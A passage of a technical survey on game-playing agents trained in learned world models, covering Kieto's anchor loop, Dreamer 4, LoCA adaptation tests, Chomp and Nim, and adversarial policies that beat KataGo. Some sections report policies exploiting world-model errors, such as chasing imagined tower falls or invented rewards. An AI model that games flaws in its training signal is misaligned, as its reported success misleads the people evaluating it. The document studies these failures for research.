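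Kieto found no warning sign inside the model, but this result is also limited to the quantities measured. None of them was an estimate of the model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several separately trained models.

The strong correlations with kills and deaths are useful to an outside observer because each game gives a single result but dozens of kills and deaths. Kieto therefore suggests that a few games per update could replace most of the 38,000 the loop used to choose between versions. These correlations come from one kind of collapse, though, and a policy that fought constantly and lost would produce a different pattern.

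Training prevented the collapse by using an *anchor*, the version of the policy with the best real results so far. It penalised the policy for choosing moves that the anchor would be unlikely to choose. To become the new anchor, a version had to win at least nine more Radiant games than the old one in a set of 300. Nine games is about one standard error, so a version that was no better could pass by luck. The final policy won 74 per cent of the games used for this selection and 70 per cent of the separate games that Kieto kept for reporting.

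### Errors on the policy's own games

Before the loop began, the world model predicted towers well on the games it had learned from, which mostly featured the reference player, scripted players and random play. It predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71 per cent of the falls it predicted really happened.

The final policy's games were different. Kieto recorded 100 of them after all the models had finished training, then started each model from many points in them and gave it the heroes' real actions. The old model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred, and only 29 per cent of those predictions were right. After 200 ticks, its errors in hero and tower health were larger than if it had predicted no change.

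This kind of error is likely to mislead training, because the policy earns a reward when an enemy tower falls. A policy that tries to bring about imagined tower falls also plays less like the games on which the model was accurate, so a test on the original recordings would miss the problem.

Retraining the model on the policy's newest games reduced its predicted tower falls to 1.16 times the real number, and 52 per cent of those predictions were right. The average error in a hero's predicted position after 200 ticks fell from 22.8 to 9.7 cells.

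To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same starting policy in each for 40 updates, with two runs per model. The starting policy won 53 per cent of its real games. After training, it won 49.0 per cent when trained in the old model and 58.2 per cent when trained in the new one.

This is the cleanest evidence in the study that the model's accuracy mattered, because the rewards and the training method were the same in both cases. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 points, but it probably understates the uncertainty because it treats the 600 games for each model as independent, although they come from only two training runs.

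### Do the policy's habits follow the model's errors?

The reference player sends all five heroes down the middle lane together, while the final policy spreads its heroes over the whole map and slowly wears the opponent down. At least three of the reference player's heroes are close together 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the final policy.

Kieto proposes that this style reflects what the world model can and can't predict. He counted several kinds of event in the retrained model and in the real game, and compared the accuracy of the model with the habits of the policy:

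| Event | Predicted number, relative to the real number | Real events predicted at about the right time | Trained policy | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 35% | 9.95 enemy towers per game | 6.2 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 20% | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 0% | Stun before 7% of kills | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | 3% | 0.13 allies reached per heal | 0.83 |

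Stuns, which briefly stop an enemy from acting, are the clearest case. They hardly exist in the model, so a policy that trains there has little reason to use them to set up a kill. Heroes also survive fights in the model that would kill them in the real game, so the policy takes too many risks. It heals about as often as the reference player, but seldom when an ally is near enough to benefit.

Kieto concludes that the trained policy is better at taking towers than the reference player, but a difference in game length weakens this comparison. The policy's games last about two and a half times as long, and it takes about 1.8 towers per 1,000 ticks, compared with about 2.8 for the reference player.

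Kieto also points out two observations that don't fit. The model predicts twice as many uses of abilities as really occur, yet the policy uses them at a normal rate. The policy also had the same style before the loop improved the model, and the loop only made that style more successful.

The policy might also avoid teamwork for reasons unrelated to the model. Coordinating five heroes is hard to learn, and the rewards may not have encouraged it enough. Training the same policy with the same rewards in the real game would help separate these explanations, but the study has no such comparison. Kieto suggests making stuns and deaths more realistic in the model, or removing them from the real game, and seeing whether the policy's habits change. Until someone does this, the measurements of the model's errors and the policy's habits make a link between them plausible but don't confirm it.

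The study is also limited by having a single author, one opponent and one run of each version of the loop. The final policy was also the best of 13 that Kieto tested on the first set of reporting games, although it did almost as well on a second, untouched set (69.3 per cent, compared with 71.0).

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Like the Doom agent, Dreamer 4 learned only from a fixed set of recordings, but these were of human rather than random play. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 one-hour games, each starting in its own randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires a series of increasingly advanced tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

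The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. It found a diamond in about seven games, or 0.7 per cent. A fixed list of prompts specified which item to pursue next, so the agent didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

The best evidence that practice in the model carried over to the game is that, after it, the same agent had higher success rates and reached each item sooner than when it had only learned to imitate the recorded players. The gains were larger for the harder items. Another agent, which imitated the same recordings but started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of games.

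Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks. Human play is a useful check because a person makes moves that the agent's policy might not. Lu and colleagues also used outside players to find errors in Pong models.

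The low rate for diamonds has several possible causes. The model may be inaccurate in the later stages of the game, the recordings may contain too few examples of those stages, or small failures may add up over thousands of actions. The overall success rate isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with real play and without human recordings, and every training run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. This result isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's rate of 0.7 per cent, which measures success per game rather than per training run.

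### Values for situations that cannot occur

A policy can also learn the wrong lesson when the model's mistake is tiny. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, study agents of the Dyna type, which learn values from real experience and from extra experience that a model generates. For each imagined move, the agent adjusts the value of the move towards

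$$\hat r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the reward and next state that the model predicts. The formula uses the agent's own estimate of how good $\hat s'$ is. If $\hat s'$ can't occur in the real game, no real experience has ever corrected that estimate.

One example is BorderWorld, a grid with a goal that pays 1 point and a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west reduces the agent's horizontal position by one almost everywhere, so a neural network is likely to predict the same change next to the border and place the agent inside it.

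Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent is ten moves from the goal, and all values start at 1 to encourage exploration. The best route to the goal is worth $0.9^9\approx0.39$. The imagined move into the wall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent prefers it. The agent never gets inside the wall in the real game, so it never learns what being there is worth.

The model gets only a single step wrong here, and the reward it predicts is correct. The value estimate is badly wrong, but only for a situation the agent can never be in. Either error would be harmless without the other.

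Aminmansour and colleagues call such estimates *hallucinated values*. They hypothesize that learning suffers when an agent adjusts the values of real states towards those of imagined ones. The same can happen with states that are possible but rare, because the agent has had too little experience of them to value them properly.

How long the error lasts depends on the method. If the agent also updates the values of imagined states, the value of being in the wall can slowly fall, because the model may predict moves from the wall back into the grid. If the agent updates only the value of the real state at the start of each imagined sequence, it never corrects the value of being in the wall.

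One remedy is to run the model backwards. From a real state, the model predicts an earlier state and an action that could have led there, and the agent adjusts the value of that action in the earlier state towards the value of the real state. If the predicted earlier state is impossible, the agent has learned a value for a situation it will never meet. This can still do some harm, because changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states.

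In BorderWorld, the backward method with multi-step updates succeeded with an imperfect model, while three other methods failed. A similar pattern appeared in three standard test tasks. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the proposed cause, because multi-step updates also spread reward information faster, which could account for part of the improvement there.

Dreamer's critic also estimates the value of imagined states. Because it is trained on those states, its estimates shouldn't be arbitrary, but they may be consistent with the model and still wrong for the real game.

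### Ten points for an impossible action

A language model can serve as a world model for games played in text. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used one for text adventures, where the player types commands and reads the replies. They wanted a language model to play as well without a record of its earlier attempts as it does with one. A "teacher" with access to the record chose commands, and a "student" without access learned to make the same choices.

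The same language model also wrote the game's replies, which produced more examples without playing the real game. In one of these imagined games, the teacher was in a closet and typed "dance". The reply was that the player can't dance there and that the score had gone up by ten points. The teacher concluded that amusing actions earn points, and next typed "sing".

The teacher tried something silly and received false evidence of success, which made "sing" a sensible next move. The student learns from such choices, although it never receives a reward itself. The teacher wasn't searching for flaws in the world model, as the evolutionary algorithm in effect did in Doom.

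In another example, the imagined reply described the closet and then included the player's next command, to pick up a pistol. Later choices would follow from a command the teacher never gave.

Gou and colleagues compared different lengths of imagined play. The percentages below show how much of the improvement from having the record the student kept without it:

| Imagined play for each example | Detective | Average of five games |
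|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 commands, with imagined replies | 19% | Not tested |
| Two commands, with one imagined reply | 68% | 57% |
| One command, with no imagined reply | 87% | 84% |

Results differed widely between games. In Acorncourt, two commands with an imagined reply worked much better than a single command (171 per cent compared with 83). In Enter, the same method left the student slightly worse than before training. Gou and colleagues don't estimate how often the world model invents rewards, so invented rewards may explain only part of the decline with longer imagined play.

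### What separates transfer from failure

One precaution is to keep rollouts short and start them from real situations, as Dreamer does. The results for Detective also favour short rollouts. But short rollouts aren't essential. Kieto's policy learned from imagined games of 1,400 ticks, and the Doom policy from games of up to 2,100 steps. Short rollouts also make the agent depend more on its value estimates, which can be wrong too.

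A second precaution is to make sure the recordings cover the situations the policy reaches. Kieto did this partly by collecting new recordings in those situations. Dreamer 4 had no new recordings and relied on penalizing the policy for straying from recorded play. This penalty also limits how much the policy can improve on the recorded players. New recordings let the policy move further from their play, but they require more play in the real game.

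The third is to choose between policies by their results in the real game. This matters most when scores in the model are misleading, as they were for both the Doom agent and Kieto's policy. It can also require a lot of real play. Kieto's loop played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions, and used about 0.2 billion real ticks compared with 0.5 billion imagined ones.

Real results can only be used to choose among the policies that training in the model produces. During Kieto's loop, the win rate rose from 33.7 to 70.2 per cent, but the heroes stayed as scattered as before and the policy still rarely used a stun to set up a kill. Someone who predicted play from the real game alone would have become more accurate about who wins while still misjudging how the policy played.

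## Do these agents replan when the game's rewards change?

An agent that plans and an agent that repeats what has worked before can play exactly the same moves in an unchanged game, but a change in the rewards can make them play differently. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the bridge in the river game, and the reward for crossing there then drops from 8 points to 3. Walking is now worth −1 + 3 = 2, less than the average of 5 for fording. The agent next plays several games that start at the bridge, so it experiences the new reward but never has to choose between walking and fording. Then it starts from the near bank again.

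An agent that plans with an up-to-date model fords straight away, because it can combine the new reward with what it has already learned about the path to the bridge. A *model-free* agent has no world model and learns the value of each move from its own results. It still values walking at 7 because it has not yet experienced a walk that ended with only 3 points. It has to repeat the walk, probably several times, before it prefers to ford.

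Taken literally, the real-game prediction is that the agent will ford as soon as the reward drops, even if it has not yet seen the new reward. A fairer version allows the agent time to experience the change, after which the prediction matches what the ideal planner would do.

Psychologists call this method *reward revaluation*. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less afterwards, it must have connected the lever with the food's new value. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, recall a related result by Edward Tolman. Rats that had explored a maze without food improved abruptly once food was added, and soon did almost as well as rats that had received food from the start. In a study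 of people by Daw and colleagues (2011), each first choice usually led to a particular second choice, and the rewards slowly changed. The participants' choices showed a mixture of habit and planning.

### The LoCA test

Daw's study inspired van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, to design a similar test for learning algorithms, called *local change adaptation* (LoCA). The game has two goals at opposite ends of the map. A *steady goal* always pays 2 points, while a *changing goal* pays 4 at first and 1 later. Nothing else gives a reward. An agent that comes close to the changing goal enters a zone that it can't leave. The test has three phases:

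1. The agent learns the original game, in which the changing goal pays 4.
2. The reward drops to 1, and every game starts inside the zone. The agent sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the map.
3. Games start all over the map again, and the agent continues to learn. At regular intervals, the testers pause the learning and check whether the agent heads for the steady goal from the middle of the map.

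Only one reward has changed, but the best move is now different almost everywhere. In van Seijen and colleagues' small grid game, which uses a discount factor of 0.97, the goal whose reward later drops is at first the better choice even if it is 22 steps further away than the steady goal. After the drop, the steady goal is the better choice even if it is 22 steps further away than the other.

Their measure, the *LoCA regret*, counts how much extra training the agent needs in the third phase:

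$$\text{regret}=\sum_i(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of games in the i-th check where the agent reaches the steady goal within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. A regret of 1,000 is equivalent to 1,000 training steps in which the agent always fails. An ideal planner switches goals before the third phase begins, so its regret is 0.

In the grid game, an agent that learned a model and recalculated the value of every position had a LoCA regret of 0. Its LoCA regret stayed at 0 when the researchers added a feature with no effect on the game, which gave it five times as many states to learn, and when they cut its learning rate to a tenth. These changes raised its regret in learning the game from scratch by factors of about 4.5 and 11. So the LoCA regret of an agent that plans this well doesn't depend on how fast it learns. But for Sarsa(λ), a standard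 model-free method, LoCA regret rose from 14,920 to 134,820 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth.

### MuZero on a changed Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. The goal whose reward changes is at the top of the hill. The car reaches the other goal, whose reward stays the same, by nearly stopping at the bottom. They tested Sarsa(λ) again for comparison.

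| Game | Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Planner that recalculates every value | 7,290 | 0 |
| Grid | Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best settings | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, settings with the highest LoCA regret | 14,450 | 6,120 |

With its best settings, MuZero needed less than a third of Sarsa(λ)'s extra training, so it reused some of what it had learned. But its regret of 2,240 is still enough time for about 20 to 30 trips to either goal, at 80 to 120 steps each, while an ideal planner would need no extra training. With less suitable settings, MuZero was not clearly better than Sarsa(λ).

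Doubling the search budget from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference, perhaps because the trips are long. Each simulation adds one node to the tree, so a search with 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, and it stops well short of both goals. The move then depends on value estimates that MuZero learned while the changing goal still gave a reward of 4, even if its model predicts the new reward correctly.

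Van Seijen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, based on models that predict several steps at once and whose predictions depend on the agent behaving as usual in between. In the grid game, LoCA regret was 1,680 with a one-step model, 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model, although the five-step model did best when the agents learned from scratch. Building an agent's habits into its predictions can therefore speed up learning in one game but make the agent slower to adapt when the game changes.

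### A pass-or-fail version

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) agree that a regret of 0 marks an adaptive agent but object to reading much into larger values. In the third phase, the agent can visit the whole map, so almost any learning method will eventually adapt. How fast it adapts also depends on how it explores and represents the game. In a game with randomness, even a perfect agent can end up at the wrong goal and get a regret above 0.

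Their version tests the agent during the second phase, while it is still learning only inside the zone. The testers start it at points all over the map and compare its average return with the best possible. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in both the first and second phases. If it never learns the original game, the test is inconclusive. PlaNet, a planning agent related to Dreamer, couldn't solve Mountain Car, so it received no LoCA regret score.

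Wan and colleagues first tried three simple planners, which stored their models as tables, on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original game about equally well, but only one passed. It used a one-step model and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen positions, including positions far from the zone. The two that failed each differed from it in one respect:

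- One recalculated only the value of its current position. During the second phase, this was always inside the zone, so values elsewhere stayed out of date.
- The other used a two-step model that assumed the agent's usual behaviour. Outside the zone, its predictions still assumed that the agent was heading for the changing goal.

Both planners scored lower than Sarsa(λ), which also failed to adapt. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to the changing goal and collected 1 point, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected none. A tester who looked only at the scores might conclude that Sarsa(λ) had adapted best, even though it was the agent that kept its old behavior.

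Wan and colleagues believe that outdated values are partly responsible for MuZero's result. The value targets in its stored games include search estimates from the time of play. For positions outside the zone, these targets still reflect the old reward, however often MuZero trains on them. This is an inference from MuZero's design, and they did not test a MuZero with fresh targets. (Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches stored positions again with a newer network, so it would be a natural candidate.)

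### Old data and forgotten data

Wan and colleagues tested two deep agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2 (the predecessor of DreamerV3). In their game, the agent sees images of a two-part arm and has to hold the arm's tip on one of two targets. Both agents learned the original game but failed after its rewards changed.

PlaNet doesn't use a value function, so outdated values can't explain its failure. The more likely cause is the *replay buffer*, the stored experience from which both agents train their models. Wan and colleagues tested each agent with its old experience kept and with it cleared when the rewards changed.

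Because DreamerV2 kept its old experience, its model continued to learn from games in which the changing goal gave a reward of 4. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that at the end of the second phase the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for that goal, when the true reward was 1. The steady goal gave 2, so if DreamerV2 plans by its model, it should still choose the changing goal. Even in the third phase, with far more training than planned, DreamerV2 didn't stop choosing the worse goal.

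After the old experience was cleared, DreamerV2's model predicted the new reward correctly but was wrong about the rest of the map. A neural network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The agent had no recent experience outside the zone, so its model was no longer training on examples of the steady goal's reward of 2.

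A buffer of intermediate size solves the problem only temporarily. In a small grid game, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that a simpler agent with a large buffer came close to the best return while most of its data about the changing goal was new and it still had some data from elsewhere. As new experience replaced the data from elsewhere, its play got worse again.

### Repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which experience the agent deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest entry when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest entry near the new one. New experience at the changing goal therefore replaces outdated experience there, and experience from the rest of the map is kept. A separate network learns from random play how few moves separate two states, and this determines which states count as near each other.

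With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed. DreamerV2's predicted reward at the changing goal fell to about 1, and it remembered the steady goal. Only the buffer had changed, so DreamerV2's pass is good evidence that its stored data caused the failure in this game. In Mountain Car, the simpler agent passed with about 30,000 stored moves, although it had failed with 4.5 million in an ordinary buffer.

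However, the games were easy to explore, and in the arm game the agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer games may also require better planning. If the rules of movement change as well as the rewards, the network that estimates distances would need retraining.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model instead. The agent groups states by their rewards and learns a separate reward prediction for each group. When it gets an unexpected reward, it deletes that group's old data and retrains only that prediction. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with the local buffer, and they also passed when the rewards were noisy and the zone became slippery. But dividing a model by reward suits a test in which one reward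 changes, so the method's advantage may be smaller in other games.

Wan and colleagues found a fix that needs no neural network. Their modified Dyna agent describes each state by a few features, so learning about one place hardly affects predictions about others. It also practises from states it has visited. It passed on Mountain Car, even when random actions replaced half of its own. A version with neural networks failed because of the same problems with old and forgotten data.

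### Newer agents

There seem to be no published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4. Recent studies of DreamerV3 mostly change the game's dynamics and keep the rewards the same. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a change in how a model car handled, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. The paper leaves reward changes to future work. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that detects a change from its own prediction errors and then discards old experience. The paper treats outdated data as a problem for DreamerV3 too, but in games whose dynamics have changed.

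A study of a different problem suggests that better data may not be enough. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all the agent's experience. On one early task, the agent's average return fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three training runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. Yet its world model still distinguished successful from unsuccessful steps there as well as before.

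Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined rollouts. Dreamer's usual training method failed to restore the skill in all three runs, whereas imitating the best quarter of the rollouts restored it in all three, so the model still held the information needed for the skill. This small, single-author study tests whether an agent keeps old skills, not whether it responds to a new reward. Still, it shows that DreamerV3 can play a task badly even when its world model predicts the task's rewards correctly.

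### What a failed test can tell an observer

The LoCA test provides black-box evidence because it uses only the agent's moves and results. But the tester must be able to change the rewards, choose where games start and let the agent keep learning. Most opponents and many outside testers can't do this because they meet an agent that has finished training. MuZero and Dreamer choose their moves from their observations, which don't include the reward. Once their networks are fixed, changing the rewards won't change how they play unless the change is visible on the screen.

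The test is also weak evidence about play in an unchanged game. Every agent that failed had first come close to the best return in the original game, so the real-game prediction was a good guide there. It became a poor guide only after the change, even though PlaNet, for example, had 250,000 steps to experience the new reward and DreamerV2 had 500,000.

A failure alone also doesn't show what caused it. DreamerV2 failed whether its old experience was kept or cleared, and Wan and colleagues could tell the two problems apart only by mapping the rewards its model predicted. Outdated values, which they suspect in MuZero, would cause a failure even with a correct model, and the model-relative prediction would then be wrong too. Repairing one part of the agent and leaving the others alone gives stronger evidence of the cause, but it requires access to the agent's training.

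Finally, the second phase guarantees that the agent sees the change, but ordinary play does not. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes a task in which stepping on lava at first takes away a point and ends the game, but later becomes safe. Like the agent that underrates the shortcut, an agent that has learned to avoid lava may never discover the change, and then even an ideal planner would keep taking the longer route around it.

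## How far is an agent from perfect play, measured from outside?

To pass the LoCA test, an agent has to come close to the best possible return, which the testers could calculate because their games were small. Nobody can calculate it for chess or Go. A high win rate in those games shows that an agent is better than its opponents, but not how far it is from perfect play.

Researchers have worked around this by testing agents on solved games, training opponents to beat them, and changing positions in ways that shouldn't affect the best move. Most of these tests used AlphaZero or programs built like it, which have the exact rules of the game. These programs' mistakes show how far an agent can fall short of perfect play without any error in a world model.

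### Solved games

In a solved game, a program can tell whether each position is a win, draw or loss under perfect play. An observer can then count the moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Chess is too large to solve, but *endgame tables* list the perfect result for every position with only a few pieces left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tables for up to six pieces to study human mistakes. Tables for seven pieces take up more than a hundred terabytes.

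In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked AlphaZero agents move by move in two smaller games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four of their own in a row. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. The player who has to take the top-left corner loses.

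The researchers recorded 60 games of self-play in each setting. They also trained a second version of the agent with an extra loss term that pulled its policy towards the solver's best moves.

| Game | AlphaZero: best moves | AlphaZero: perfect games | With solver's help: best moves | With solver's help: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
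| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Chomp percentages cover only positions that the player to move could win, since in a lost position every move is equally bad. The first player can always win at Chomp, but on both boards AlphaZero made a losing first move in all 60 games. These games come from only three random seeds, so a few agents may have repeated the same mistake.

The figure for Connect Four probably overstates how badly the agent played. The solver ranks a fast win above a slow one, so it counts a slower winning move as a mistake. But some mistakes did matter. The first player can force a win from the start, yet many middle positions in the example game that Kong and colleagues describe were draws.

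On square Chomp boards (9×9 and 10×10), AlphaZero found the best move on every winning turn of the example games. The winning strategy on a square board is simple: take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such simple strategy is known for rectangles in general, and AlphaZero no longer played perfectly when the board had one extra column.

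The solver's help changed only what the policy learned, not the search or the rules. So in Chomp, the agent could play far better than its own self-play had taught it to. But even the agent with 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions that the researchers reached by random moves.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish a *champion* from an *expert*. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows well. An expert plays the best move in every legal position.

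They studied Nim, in which players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent in such a position. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, because 1, 3, 5 and 7 (001, 011, 101 and 111) have an even number of ones in each column.

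A player can be a champion at Nim without knowing this rule. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every move after that is forced, so the first player needs to know only the opening move. But if some of the small heaps have already gone, the right move depends on whether the number left is even or odd, and an agent that has memorised the opening may not know which move to make.

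Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on three sizes of Nim and checked whether the value network could tell won positions from lost ones, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than random either. Neural networks have difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even, because every counter matters. If one small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest gives no clue to who is winning, whereas most of a Go board is usually a good guide to the whole.

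These figures are for the networks alone. The complete agent also searches, running 50 to 100 simulations per move, so its moves may be better than the percentages suggest. The figures are also internal evidence, since an outside observer would see only the agent's moves.

Chess programs have similar gaps. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's search didn't find the mate after examining more than a million positions. An older kind of search that tries every move would find it almost at once. Leela's policy prior gave the winning move a probability of 16.5 per cent and a worse move 35.9 per cent.

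An agent can achieve perfect results while misjudging many positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), AlphaZero played a game small enough to list every position, and it learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result. Yet its value estimates were often wrong, especially for positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

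### Exploitability

For games that nobody has solved, an observer can look for an opponent that beats the agent. The *best response* to an agent is the strategy that does best against that agent in particular. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use it to measure the distance from perfect play. Let $u(o,\pi)$ be the average score of opponent o against an agent with policy π, when each plays both sides equally often and a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The agent's *exploitability* is

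$$E(\pi)=\max_{o}\,u(o,\pi)$$

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because any advantage of moving first cancels out when it plays both sides. An agent that some opponent always beats has an exploitability of 1.

Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, so any single opponent's average score against the agent is a lower bound on it. If one opponent averages 0.4, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.4, and a better opponent might raise that bound.

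Ordinary match results can fail to reveal exploitability at all. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1 and a player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0, yet they break even on average when they play each other.

Timbers and colleagues find good opponents for an agent by keeping its policy fixed. The agent's replies then become part of the environment, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to beat it. They tested the method in games where exploitability can be calculated exactly. In a small poker game, the learned opponent found 86 per cent of the exploitability of a random player. In a larger one, it found 69 per cent for a player who always calls. The method's lower bound on exploitability can therefore be well below the true value.

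A failed attempt to beat the agent doesn't show that it can't be exploited. In chess, the method beat an early version of an AlphaZero replica but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent trained to beat them never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Without search, the replica lost even to Stockfish's lowest level, so it was not a strong player.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games without chance. A strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can always force has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find an opponent that beats the program.

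### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play and searches with the exact rules, much like AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict replies during its own search but had no access to the network's weights.

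Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go. Under the scoring rules that KataGo used in training, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain there, even if those stones can't be saved. Human players would remove them first, and KataGo would win. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their AlphaZero replica. Once KataGo had a rule against risky passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

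In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, and then captures it. This weakness is unrelated to scoring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

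If the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3 per cent win rate means an exploitability of at least about 0.95. At 4,096 visits (a visit is roughly one simulation), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps against the adversary but doesn't remove the vulnerability. KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and its prediction often changed only one move before the capture.

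The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not played in training.

People can use the method without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, in one case after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since repeated it against KataGo and four other programs. None of these players needed access to any network, so this is strictly black-box evidence.

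KataGo loses a huge group in this way because its network misjudges the ring and the search often fails to correct the error. The loss looks like a failure to understand the rules, even though KataGo has no learned rules that could be wrong. If MuZero lost a game in the same way, an observer therefore couldn't conclude that its world model was at fault.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

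Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program the researchers built from a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches.

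| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

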